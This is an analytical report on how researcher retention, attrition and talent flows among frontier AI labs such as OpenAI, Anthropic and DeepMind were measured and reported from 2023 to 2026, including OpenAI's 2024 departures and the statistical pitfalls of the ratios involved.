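# Who gained and who lost researchers: reported retention and talent flows among frontier AI labs, 2023–2026

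## What retention rates and talent flows measure

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They compete for a fairly small pool of researchers and engineers. Between 2023 and 2026, venture investors, data firms and reporters published figures on which labs were keeping these people and which were losing them. Headline writers tend to call all of these figures "retention", but they measure several different things, so a lab can look excellent on one measure and mediocre on another even when both figures are correct.

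### The labs

Five companies account for most of the moves. OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 later that year, according to The Information. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion in new investment from SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon in *Scaling AI for everyone*.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, was much smaller. By The Information's count, it grew from 85 people to 300 over the same year. It had about 940 at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), citing the company's stock market filing. The increase from 85 was roughly sixtyfold in under four years. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026, but outside shareholders do not control it. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026),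 a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake elects the majority of the board.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs its AI research in-house. Elon Musk's xAI now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*). SpaceX went public in June 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

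Good headcounts for these three, and for OpenAI in 2026, are scarcer than for Anthropic. Meta is the hardest case because LinkedIn does not list its AI group separately from the rest of the company. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025, 2026) therefore left Meta AI out of its comparisons of labs in both years. When a chart shows "Meta" next to Anthropic, the bar may represent the whole company, most of whose engineers do not work on training frontier models.

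A few hundred AI researchers changing jobs gets more attention than it would in most industries. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that only a small group has the experience to train frontier models, and that their work affects how fast a lab's models improve and whom it can recruit next. Zeki Data, the British firm whose analysis Nolan reported, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. Three hundred moves would be about 1.4% of them. Pay also indicates the stakes. OpenAI's UK arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025, who cost about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). Outsiders also see very little of what happens inside a lab, so they treat departures as hints about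 it.

### Where the numbers come from

Most of the percentages and ratios come from online profiles that people write themselves. SignalFire takes its retention figures from public LinkedIn profiles and warns that these may contain errors or incomplete dates. Someone who leaves without updating their profile still appears to be an employee. Zeki also uses public information, so it may undercount. Press reports supply headcounts and the names of people who left, but famous people are overrepresented. Author lists on research papers are complete and anyone can check them, but each covers one team at one moment. Company filings are the most dependable source for total staff and pay, because the company is answerable for them. But they cover all employees, so Anthropic's 5,300 includes lawyers and salespeople as well as researchers. A headcount alone also can't distinguish a company that hired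 1,000 people and lost none from one that hired 1,500 and lost 500.

### Five measures

The two-year retention rate is the share of a group of hires still at the company two years after joining. SignalFire's widely repeated 80% figure for Anthropic is a two-year retention rate. Fortune (2025) paraphrased it as the rate for employees "hired over the last two years", which would be a different measure and much easier to score well on, because it would include people who had only just joined. The two-year rate also excludes departures after the second anniversary, so it could stay high even if a lab's longer-serving employees left.

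The attrition rate is the share of staff who leave in a year, whatever their length of service. SignalFire's 2026 report put it at about 9% for engineers at twelve large technology companies and about 13% for sales and design staff. If everyone at a company were equally likely to leave each year, retention could be calculated from attrition. At 9% a year, 83% of hires would remain after two years (0.91 × 0.91), and at 15% a year, 72% would.

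Real workforces don't lose people at a constant rate. SignalFire's 2025 report says Meta kept 64% of hires for two years, which converts to losing 20% a year. That is more than double SignalFire's 9% figure for engineers at a group of companies that includes Meta. The two figures cover different years and different staff, so they needn't match, but the gap is probably partly because recent hires leave faster than long-serving staff. Comparing one company's retention rate with another's attrition rate is therefore unreliable, even after the conversion.

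The hires-to-departures ratio is the number of people who join a company divided by the number who leave it over the same period. A ratio of 2 means that two people join for each one who leaves. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) multiplies the ratio by 100, so a score of 100 means that equal numbers join and leave, and treats a higher score as a sign of both retention and demand for engineers. Zeki calls the same quantity an arrivals-to-departures ratio.

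The directional ratio is the number of moves from company A to company B divided by the number from B to A. SignalFire's eight-to-one figure for OpenAI and Anthropic is an example. The ratio is easy to confuse with net flow, which is the number of people who move from A to B minus the number who move from B to A. If 80 people move from A to B and 10 move from B to A, the ratio is 8 and the net flow is 70. If 8 people move from A to B and 1 moves from B to A, the ratio is still 8, but the net flow is 7, and one more move from B to A would cut the ratio to 4.

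A named-group count measures how many people on a complete, fixed list, such as a company's co-founders or a paper's authors, are still at the lab. This avoids sampling problems and disputes about who belongs on the list. But somebody chose the list, quite possibly because a well-known person on it had just left, and the number remaining usually falls over time. By Zeki's count, 13 of the 29 named authors on DeepMind's 2021 paper about AlphaFold2, its system for predicting protein structures, have left. That is roughly 11% a year over about five years, not far from the 9% yardstick for ordinary engineers. The count doesn't show whether those 13 were unusually hard to replace.

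### Fast growth flatters the hires-to-departures ratio

The hires-to-departures ratio is the most likely of the five measures to mislead, because it mixes how many people leave with how fast the company is growing, as a made-up example shows. Calculations from here on are this report's own unless a source is named.

On a chart of hires per departure, a fast-growing lab can look better at retaining staff than a slower-growing lab with the same attrition. For example, if two labs each start the year with 1,000 people and lose 150, both have 15% attrition. If one doubles to 2,000, it has hired 1,150 people, or 7.7 per departure. If the other grows 10% to 1,100, it has hired 250, or 1.7 per departure. The first lab's ratio is more than four times the second's.

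Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025), which covered SignalFire's August 2025 report, based its headline on the finding that two engineers had joined Meta for each one who left. That ratio combines hiring and leaving, so a company with ordinary attrition can reach two-to-one by recruiting hard enough. SignalFire acknowledged part of the problem in a caveat, carried by OODA Loop, that established companies like Meta and Google should not be expected to grow as fast as young ones.

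The distortion is easy to undo when the company's growth rate is also public. Call the starting staff S, the year's hires H and its departures D. The ratio R is H ÷ D, so H = R × D. Growth in people is hires minus departures, which is R × D − D, or (R − 1) × D. Dividing both sides by S turns growth in people into the growth rate, and rearranging gives:

departures as a share of starting staff = growth rate ÷ (ratio − 1)

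For the doubling lab this is 1.00 ÷ 6.67, or 15%. For the slower one it is 0.10 ÷ 0.67, also 15%. Run the other way, the formula gives the ratio that any mix of growth and attrition will produce:

| Growth in the year | Ratio at 10% attrition | Ratio at 15% attrition | Ratio at 30% attrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

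The ratio of hires to departures can rank labs in the opposite order from retention, because it also depends on growth. A lab that loses 30% of its staff in a year but still doubles in size has a ratio of 4.3, while a lab that loses only 10% and grows by 10% has a ratio of 2.0.

For the formula to work, the growth rate and the ratio have to cover the same people over the same year. A growth rate averaged over several years is only a rough substitute. Staff who arrive through an acquisition or a transfer from the parent company can also distort the result if only one of the figures includes them. Rounding matters a lot when the ratio is close to 1. If a company grows 1% and its published ratio is 1.1, the formula gives 10%, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.05 to 1.15, which gives results from 20% down to about 7%.

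The attrition rate also depends on the denominator. Some of the doubling lab's 150 leavers were probably hired that same year, in which case fewer than 15% of its original staff left. Its attrition would be 10% if measured against its average headcount of 1,500, and the slower lab's would be about 14% on the same basis. Dividing by starting staff gives a fast-growing company a higher rate than dividing by average headcount, so a fair comparison has to use the same denominator for every lab.

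Published ratios of hires to departures differ widely. SignalFire's August 2025 report described Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as all growing their engineering teams two to three times faster than they were losing people. Zeki's ratios for 2025 are 22 for Anthropic, 5.7 for OpenAI and 3 for Meta. The two firms count different jobs. SignalFire looks at engineers by title, while Zeki includes research scientists and leaves out managers. SignalFire's wording is also ambiguous, since "growing" could mean net growth, in which case each of its ratios should be one higher. Neither point clearly explains a gap as wide as Anthropic's. The gap matters because, for a lab that doubles in a year, a ratio of 3 implies departures equal to 50% of starting staff, while a ratio of 22 implies under 5%.

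### Company size distorts the directional ratio

Directional ratios have a similar weakness because they depend on company size. Suppose one company has 3,000 researchers and another has 1,000, and 2% of the researchers at each move to the other in a given year. The larger company loses 60 people and gains 20, so the directional ratio is three to one in favour of the smaller company, even though researchers at both were equally likely to switch. The ratio of moves equals the ratio of individual likelihoods multiplied by the ratio of headcounts, so dividing it by the headcount ratio gives the ratio of likelihoods.

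OpenAI was about 2.6 times as large as Anthropic by The Information's late-2023 headcounts, so if employees at both had been equally willing to switch, about 2.6 would have moved to Anthropic for each one who moved to OpenAI. SignalFire acknowledged this effect for DeepMind, attributing a ratio of nearly eleven to one partly to its "larger, tenured team". But it still described the OpenAI ratio by saying engineers were eight times "more likely" to go to Anthropic than the reverse, and Fortune repeated the phrase. A count of moves has to be adjusted for the size of each lab before it can support a claim about how likely an individual engineer is to move.

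Growth can also skew this ratio, even between companies of the same size. If each of the two 1,000-person labs above recruited 2% of its new hires from the other, the doubling lab would get 23 of its 1,150 hires from the slower one, and the slower lab would get 5 of its 250 hires from the doubling one. The ratio would be 4.6 to one only because the doubling lab had more jobs to fill.

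## 2023–2024: departures from OpenAI

OpenAI more than doubled in size during 2023, from 375 employees to 770, and Anthropic more than tripled. Other AI startups also grew quickly. The Information reported that Cohere, which also trains language models, grew from 150 to 275 people, and the video-generation company Synthesia from 139 to 300. By September 2024, OpenAI had more than 1,700 employees, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI, still haunted by its chaotic past, is trying to grow up* (2024).

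Growth on this scale raises the number of departures even if the departure rate stays the same. At 9% a year, SignalFire's figure for engineers at large technology companies, a company of 375 loses about 34 people a year, one of 770 loses about 69, and one of 1,700 loses about 153. OpenAI's average headcount between late 2023 and September 2024 was roughly 1,200, so about 110 departures in a year would have been unremarkable. Press coverage in 2024 mostly listed the people who left, and a list of twenty names looks long regardless of the company's size.

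### The November 2023 letter

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. Greg Brockman, the company's president, decided to leave with him. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire both men and the rest of the staff. About 500 employees signed a letter telling the board to resign, and more than 700 had signed by Monday afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed by the end of Monday. Altman returned as chief executive five days after the board fired him.

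In 2023, 97% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave. WIRED's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* (2023) reports that the signers wrote that they "may" quit and join Altman at Microsoft if the board stayed. Altman returned within days, so they never had to decide whether to leave.

They also had reasons to sign that had little to do with wanting to work at Microsoft. Outside investors were due to buy some of the employees' shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged that the deal was almost certain to collapse without Altman. According to Wccftech's summary, several current and former employees told Business Insider in December that the threat to move to Microsoft had been largely a bluff and that some people had felt pressure to sign.

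The threat worked anyway. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the former director Helen Toner testified that Microsoft's offer had made it much more credible that staff would leave together, according to California Insider. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had worried about a mass departure, Courthouse News reported. Microsoft had finished the legal work on a subsidiary to employ the staff within 24 hours of the firing, according to The American Bazaar. The letter is therefore good evidence of the staff's bargaining power, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many of them wanted to leave.

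It did leave a nearly complete list of employees, which makes it possible to check who stayed. For *OpenAI's leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* (2024), Sherwood News asked Live Data Technologies, a firm that tracks job changes, to look up the 702 names on the latest version of the list its reporters could find. By September 2024, 41 of them had left, or about 6%. At 9% a year, a group of that size would have lost about 53 people over the same ten months.

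The true number is almost certainly higher than 41, because Live Data relied on public sources such as LinkedIn, which miss some departures. The list also omits about 68 employees, and Sherwood News noted that many of the best-known people who left had not signed. If all 68 had left too, OpenAI would have lost 109 of its 770 people, or 14%. If Live Data had also missed half of the signers who left, the total would be 150, or 19%. Even under both assumptions, which are fairly extreme, about four-fifths of the staff would have stayed.

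### Who left in 2024, and where they went

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder who had returned to OpenAI about a year earlier, left in February 2024. William Saunders also left that month. He was a researcher on the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, and Cullen O'Keefe, a policy researcher, left in April. OpenAI had also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, reportedly for leaking information (Fortune, 2024).

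On 14 May the Superalignment team lost both of its leaders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another co-founder, went on to start Safe Superintelligence, and Jan Leike joined Anthropic. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time (Nolan, 2025). Sutskever had in practice left about six months before the date used in counts of departures. The New York Times reported that he had not come back to work since he voted to fire Altman and then signed the letter asking for Altman's return.

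OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work under John Schulman, also a co-founder. In August Schulman left for Anthropic too, but he gave a different reason from Leike's, saying he wanted to return to hands-on technical work. Fortune (2024) reported that Peter Deng, a vice president in charge of consumer products, left at about the same time and that Brockman began a long leave of absence.

The most senior departures came on 25 September, when Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, announced that she was leaving. A few hours later Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president who ran a research team, announced that they were leaving too. In a letter to staff, Altman described the three exits as amicable and uncoordinated, according to Fortune (2024). Murati later founded the startup Thinking Machines Lab. Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, resigned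 in October. Steven Adler, another safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left.

Among the people whose next employer Sherwood News named, Leike, Schulman and the safety researcher Steven Bills went to Anthropic. That fits the eight-to-one ratio of moves that Fortune reported in 2025, but three people are far too few to estimate a ratio.

Some of the changes in these months were internal moves, not departures. Fortune (2024) reported that when OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team, it moved the staff to other teams. Aleksander Madry, who had led a team studying catastrophic risks, moved to a different research project inside the company after a disagreement about where his team belonged. The closure of a safety team doesn't show how many researchers a company lost, though it may well reflect the company's priorities.

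Lists of "leaders" had the opposite problem of including people who had never been on the staff. Business Insider's list of ten people who had left since the crisis begins with Toner, who was a board member.

Why people left is harder to establish, partly because of what OpenAI asked them to sign. Vox (2024) reported in May that, under the company's exit paperwork, some departing employees could lose shares potentially worth millions of dollars if they criticised it. Altman acknowledged that the documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity and said that OpenAI was changing it. The terms directly caused at least one departure, that of the researcher Todor Markov. He announced his resignation in June in an internal message, writing that the company's leaders had repeatedly misled employees about the terms.

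The agreements' larger effect was probably on what people said. In June, a group of current and former employees published an open letter about the risks of AI, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that the accusations were thin because the agreements kept the signers from saying more. For similar reasons, some former executives would talk to The New York Times only anonymously. A polite or silent exit in early 2024 is therefore weak evidence that someone left on good terms, though it isn't evidence of a hidden grievance either.

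### The estimate that nearly half the safety staff left

Reports that OpenAI lost half of its safety researchers mostly go back to one person. In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 were left, a loss of about 47% (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work, and AGI safety is research on preventing such systems from causing a catastrophe.

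Kokotajlo knew the group well, but he had left in April, so his count of who remained in August was probably partly second-hand. He was also a public critic of OpenAI. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial, but didn't offer a different number.

We can roughly check Kokotajlo's estimate of how many people left against the names. Goldman lists eight people who left after Sutskever and Leike, which makes ten. Adding Kokotajlo, Saunders, Aschenbrenner and O'Keefe makes fourteen, the difference between 30 and 16. The match is probably partly luck, since nobody has published the list of 30 and a few of the names are debatable. Schulman had been running the safety work for only about three months, and Aschenbrenner didn't choose to leave. Still, about fourteen departures looks right, though outsiders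 can't check the total of 30.

Other writers then repeated the figure less precisely. By October, Fortune was describing it as around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff", and Obsolete's *End of an Era* as more than half of those working on AGI safety. Kokotajlo had said nearly half, and was referring only to people working on long-term risks. OpenAI had other staff working on the safety of its existing models, and some former members of the Superalignment team were doing similar work on other teams.

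Kokotajlo thought the resignations reflected a shift towards products and away from research, but he didn't claim to know everyone's reasons. He described people "individually giving up" rather than leaving as a group. Altman also said people had left individually, although he and Kokotajlo were talking about different people.

### The co-founders

OpenAI named nine founding members and two co-chairs, Altman and Musk, in its founding announcement in late 2015, a copy of which is on the Future of Life Institute's website. Most co-founder counts use those eleven people. Three were still with the company at the end of 2024: Altman, Wojciech Zaremba, and Brockman, who had been on leave for part of the year. The New York Times counted three remaining out of thirteen, using a longer list of people who helped found the company.

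Eight of OpenAI's eleven co-founders had left by the end of 2024, most of them years before the board crisis. According to Siegler, a technology writer, Vicki Cheung left in 2017, Durk Kingma and Musk left in 2018, and Pamela Vagata may have stayed for less than a year. Trevor Blackwell had also left long before. Only Karpathy, Sutskever and Schulman left in 2024, and Karpathy had already left once in 2017. The more useful denominator for 2024 is the six co-founders who were working at OpenAI when the year began, half of whom left during it.

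Two or three co-founders remain at OpenAI today, depending on whether its nonprofit arm, the OpenAI Foundation, counts as OpenAI. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that Zaremba was joining the foundation as Head of AI Resilience. *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) reports that the move took him out of frontier research. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* therefore counts only Altman and Brockman. Brockman had taken leave but stayed with the company. In August 2026, a source told Axios that he was in "founder mode" and meeting more teams and customers than ever (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026).

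### Was it an exodus?

For the company as a whole, no. For the people working on AGI safety, it's a fair description.

| Group at OpenAI | People at the start | Left | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers of the letter, November 2023 to September 2024 | 702 | 41 | 6% |
| All staff over the same period, if every non-signer left | 770 | 109 | 14% |
| Staff working on AGI safety, 2024 up to August | about 30 | about 14 | about 47% |
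| Co-founders still at the company, during 2024 | 6 | 3 | 50% |

At the 14% rate, which is a deliberately high guess, about four of the 30 safety staff would have left. Kokotajlo's estimate implies that fourteen did, over a slightly shorter period. This gap doesn't depend much on his total being right, because OpenAI would have needed about 100 people working on AGI safety for fourteen departures to be 14%. The co-founders' 50% is much less informative, because one more or one fewer departure would have changed it by 17 points.

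Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate a proper departure rate for OpenAI's executives and senior researchers. Seetharaman (2024) reported in *The Reason So Many Senior Executives Are Leaving OpenAI* that more than 20 researchers and executives quit between January and late September 2024. Twenty departures would be under 3% of the 770 people there in late 2023. Technical staff might be a better comparison. LinkedIn data cited by eFinancialCareers in autumn 2024 showed fewer than 400 "members of technical staff" a year earlier, so twenty departures would be a little over 5% of them if all twenty had held that title, which they didn't. The rate isn't alarming, but the seniority of those who left is more striking, since OpenAI lost its chief scientist, chief technology officer and chief research officer within five months.

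During the crisis, OpenAI's staff posted the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and a year later Obsolete observed that those people were "mostly different". This is true, but hiring explains it. When a company grows from 770 to 1,700 employees, 55% of its staff are new even if nobody leaves.

The New York Times reported that 80% of OpenAI's 1,700 employees had started after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which leaves about 340 who started earlier. OpenAI had only 375 employees in February 2023, and some of them had presumably joined since November, so at least 91% of the staff from before ChatGPT would still have been there almost two years later. This estimate is rough because it is sensitive to rounding. If the share of newer staff was really 82%, the minimum retention rate would be about 82% instead of 91%. Either rate is hard to reconcile with a mass departure.

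Money may partly explain why employees stayed. OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $157 billion in its autumn 2024 funding round, which gave staff a good reason to keep their jobs whatever they thought of management.

OpenAI defended the departures as normal for a company growing so quickly. In a post that Quartz quoted, Altman wrote that leadership changes were "a natural part of companies", but conceded that the September exits had been abrupt. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told The New York Times that such turnover was common and that the attention on OpenAI magnified it. The turnover figures mostly support this defence for the workforce as a whole, but not for the AGI safety staff, who left at several times the rate of their colleagues.

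OpenAI would also have done very well in 2024 on a chart of hires per departure. It added about 930 people, net, in the ten months after the letter. With 109 departures, that is about 9.5 hires for each person who left, compared with the 5.7 that Zeki gives for OpenAI in 2025. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because the 109 excludes anyone who both joined and left after the letter. The ratio also depends heavily on the source of the headcount. The LinkedIn data behind eFinancialCareers' article put OpenAI at more than 3,000 employees when press reports had it at 1,700. Using 3,000 with the same 109 departures raises the ratio to more than 21.

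## The 2025 claim that Anthropic kept staff best

On 20 May 2025, SignalFire published figures comparing how well AI labs kept their staff. Among people hired at least two years earlier, 80% of Anthropic's were still at the company at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire also wrote that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio of moves from DeepMind to Anthropic was nearly eleven to one.

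These six numbers suggest that Anthropic and DeepMind kept staff about equally well, and that both probably did better than OpenAI. They became the usual evidence that Anthropic keeps its people best, but they don't support that stronger claim. Engineers did move mostly towards Anthropic, but by something like three or four to one after adjusting for the labs' sizes.

### What SignalFire counted

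SignalFire used data from LinkedIn profiles, which have the weaknesses already described. It left out xAI and the Chinese lab DeepSeek because neither had operated for the whole of 2023 and 2024, and Meta because it couldn't separate the AI unit from the rest of the company. Anthropic ranked first among the three remaining labs, two percentage points ahead of DeepMind, though SignalFire described this in the report's subtitle as "80% retention dominance".

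Meta's 64% retention rate covers the whole company, which had large layoffs in late 2022 and 2023, and does not distinguish people who resigned from people who lost their jobs. It is therefore very weak evidence about whether Meta's AI researchers wanted to leave.

The figures also don't separate researchers from other staff. The retention rates cover all employees, so a recruiter who stayed at Anthropic counts as much as a scientist who did. The eight-to-one and eleven-to-one ratios cover engineers.

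It's less clear which hires SignalFire followed, and reporters described the group in different ways. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune, reported an 80% rate for employees "hired over the last two years". If a lab hires at a steady pace and loses people at a constant rate, the average person in that group was hired only a year ago. A lab with 80% retention on SignalFire's definition would therefore score about 90% on Fortune's. If the 80% figure instead used Fortune's definition, only about 63% of hires would have stayed for two full years, which would put Anthropic slightly below Meta.

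TechRepublic's version is closer to SignalFire's. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, described people hired "between 2021 and early 2023" who were still at the company two years later. For Anthropic, this matches SignalFire's wording because the company started in 2021 and early 2023 was about two years before the report.

The two descriptions differ for OpenAI because it had been hiring since 2015. "Hired at least two years ago" could include people hired from that year on, while Jackson's group begins in 2021. This affects the comparison because former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Any founder who left OpenAI within two years of joining would lower OpenAI's retention rate in the wider group but wouldn't appear in Jackson's.

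SignalFire's method note gives the period of the lab analysis as 2023–2024, which suggests a third possibility. If employees reached their second anniversaries in those years, they joined in 2021 or 2022. This seems the most natural reading, though SignalFire doesn't say so explicitly.

### Two points and thirteen points

SignalFire didn't publish the number of people behind each percentage, so any test of the gaps has to assume one. The most convenient stand-ins are the early-2023 headcounts in Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, which were 85 for Anthropic and 375 for OpenAI. Both leave out people who had joined and left by then, and OpenAI's includes some who joined before 2021, but they should be about the right size.

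Even if every hire at a lab had the same chance of staying, the share who actually stayed would vary by luck. The standard error measures how large that variation typically is. For a share p of n people it is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n):

- Anthropic: √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 85), or about 4.3 percentage points.
- OpenAI: √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 375), or about 2.4 points.

Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind is less than half of Anthropic's own standard error, so it is too small to show a real difference, however many people DeepMind had. In a group of 85, two points is fewer than two people. The way SignalFire treated founders could also explain the whole lead. If it counted Anthropic's seven co-founders as hires, then 61 of the other 78 people stayed, which is 78%, the same as DeepMind's rate.

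DeepMind's retention figure may also be too low. LinkedIn lists DeepMind separately from Google, so an engineer who moved from DeepMind to another Google team could look like someone who had left. SignalFire noted in August 2025 that big companies can move engineers between subsidiaries, which helps retain them.

The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance. It is 2.6 times the standard error of the difference, which is 5.0 points (the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared standard errors). Chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in a hundred. The 95% confidence interval for the true gap is about 3 to 23 points, so Anthropic was probably ahead, but its lead could have been small or large.

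That calculation is somewhat generous. If SignalFire found usable profiles for only half of the people, the gap would be 1.9 standard errors, just short of the conventional threshold of two. The formula also assumes that people decide independently whether to leave, and they often don't. Nolan cites a Reuters report that Mira Murati had hired 20 people from OpenAI before she announced her startup in February 2025. If all 20 had been in the group of 375 and had left before their second anniversary, they would account for five of the 13 points. Most of them probably don't meet both conditions, but a few group departures could change the figure noticeably.

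#### Who is missing from the profiles

Standard errors measure only random variation, not the bias that would arise if the profiles SignalFire could read are unrepresentative. A larger sample wouldn't fix that bias.

Retention figures can miss people who leave without updating their public profiles. Jackson gives the example of Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta that summer but hadn't changed theirs. They moved too late to affect the May figures, but in a group of 85, two such profiles would add 2.4 points to the retention rate, more than Anthropic's lead over DeepMind.

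Out-of-date profiles raise every lab's retention rate, so they distort the comparison only if they are more common at one lab than at another. To create the whole gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, a large share of the people who left Anthropic, about 39%, would have needed out-of-date profiles while everyone who left OpenAI kept theirs current.

People with no LinkedIn profile are a separate problem. Their absence doesn't bias the retention figures if stayers and leavers are equally likely to have profiles, but it would inflate Anthropic's figure if stayers there were much more likely to have one. In SignalFire's figures, the odds of staying are 4 to 1 at Anthropic and about 2 to 1 at OpenAI. For missing profiles to explain that gap, the share of stayers with profiles divided by the share of leavers with profiles would have to be about twice as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI. A 13% difference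 in that ratio would explain the gap between Anthropic and DeepMind.

So the comparison with OpenAI can survive moderately bad data and the comparison with DeepMind can't.

#### OpenAI's 67% looks low

The data on OpenAI may have been inaccurate. Keeping 67% of hires for two years means losing about 18% a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have lost about 108 of the 702 people who signed the November 2023 letter by September 2024. Live Data Technologies, using similar public profiles, found that 41 had left.

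The New York Times' figures support the same conclusion, implying that at least 82% to 91% of the staff from before ChatGPT were still at OpenAI nearly two years later. None of these groups is the same as SignalFire's, and new hires tend to leave sooner than established staff. But about half of OpenAI's staff in late 2023 were new, so this tendency can't explain much of the difference between SignalFire's and Live Data's figures.

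SignalFire doesn't say how it treated interns and other people on short contracts. It may have counted them as hires that OpenAI failed to keep. If so, Anthropic's 80% may also be too low, and the size of the gap would depend on which lab had more of them.

SignalFire's longer-term data provide a rough benchmark. In August 2025 it reported that just over 52% of engineers at established companies stayed for four years, down from nearly 59% in 2015. If people left at a constant rate, 52% after four years would mean 72% after two. The true two-year figure is probably a little lower, because people leave faster at the beginning. By this benchmark, OpenAI's retention was ordinary or slightly below, as SignalFire also said when it compared OpenAI with the large technology companies. Anthropic's 80% was good, but its eight-point lead over the benchmark is slightly less than two standard errors for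 a group of 85. The benchmark also covers only engineers, while the 80% covers all staff.

### Eight to one

The Business Insider headline *OpenAI engineers are 8 times as likely to join Anthropic* (Rollet, 2025) also presented SignalFire's figure as a likelihood. The figure is almost certainly a ratio of moves, because SignalFire partly explained the DeepMind ratio by team size, which it would have had no reason to do if it had already adjusted for size. If the figure were a ratio of likelihoods, about 21 engineers would have had to move from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who moved the other way.

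Dividing the eight by the headcount ratio adjusts for size, but the answer depends on the date, because Anthropic was catching up:

| Headcounts from | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI ÷ Anthropic | 8 ÷ that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Late 2024 | 1,700 | 940 | 1.8 | 4.4 |

SignalFire gives no dates for the moves, but its retention analysis of the labs covered 2023 and 2024. Based on headcounts from late 2023, near the middle of that period, an OpenAI employee was about three times as likely to move to Anthropic as an Anthropic employee was to move to OpenAI. The headcounts include all staff because nobody has published the number of engineers at each lab on the same dates.

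Moves also depend on how many jobs the other lab has to fill, and OpenAI had more. It added about 930 people in the ten months after the November 2023 letter, while Anthropic added about 640 between late 2023 and the end of 2024. If the number of moves is proportional to both the staff at the old lab and the openings at the new one, and researchers prefer neither lab, the expected ratio is (770 × 640) ÷ (300 × 930), or about 1.8 moves to Anthropic for each move to OpenAI. The reported ratio is 4.5 times that, so three is probably a fair central guess and might be a bit low.

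A bigger problem is that SignalFire didn't publish the number of moves. If there were only nine, split eight to one, the ratio would mean very little, because given the late-2023 headcounts, a split at least that lopsided would happen about 23% of the time even if people at both labs were equally willing to switch. With 45 moves, split 40 to 5, it would happen less than 1% of the time. The larger number is plausible because OpenAI was losing dozens of people a year on any estimate, but it is still a guess.

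No comparable headcount is available to adjust DeepMind's ratio for size. For size alone to produce a ratio of eleven to one, DeepMind would have needed about 3,300 people when Anthropic had 300. It was certainly much larger than Anthropic, so size explains a good part of the ratio and possibly most of it. However, DeepMind reportedly kept some departing researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months, on full pay, so its most recent losses would not have shown up on LinkedIn.

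None of these adjustments reverses the direction of the OpenAI moves, though they make it less surprising. A lab three times as attractive as its rival is doing well, but small startups with fast-rising share prices often attract people from larger ones.

### The hiring ratios don't fit 80% retention

In August 2025, news outlets again reported SignalFire's data, this time as ratios of engineers hired to engineers who left. Tech Today's *Anthropic’s Ascent in the AI Talent War* credits the Wall Street Journal with reporting the ratios. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* lists them as 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google, and treats them as evidence of Anthropic's "retention advantage".

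These numbers are hard to reconcile with the retention figures from May. Keeping 80% of hires for two years means losing about 10.6% a year (1 − √0.80). A company that doubles in a year while losing 10.6% of its starting staff has to hire 110.6 people for every 100 it started with, or 10.5 per departure. If people hired during the year leave at the same rate, the ratio falls to about seven, still far above 2.68.

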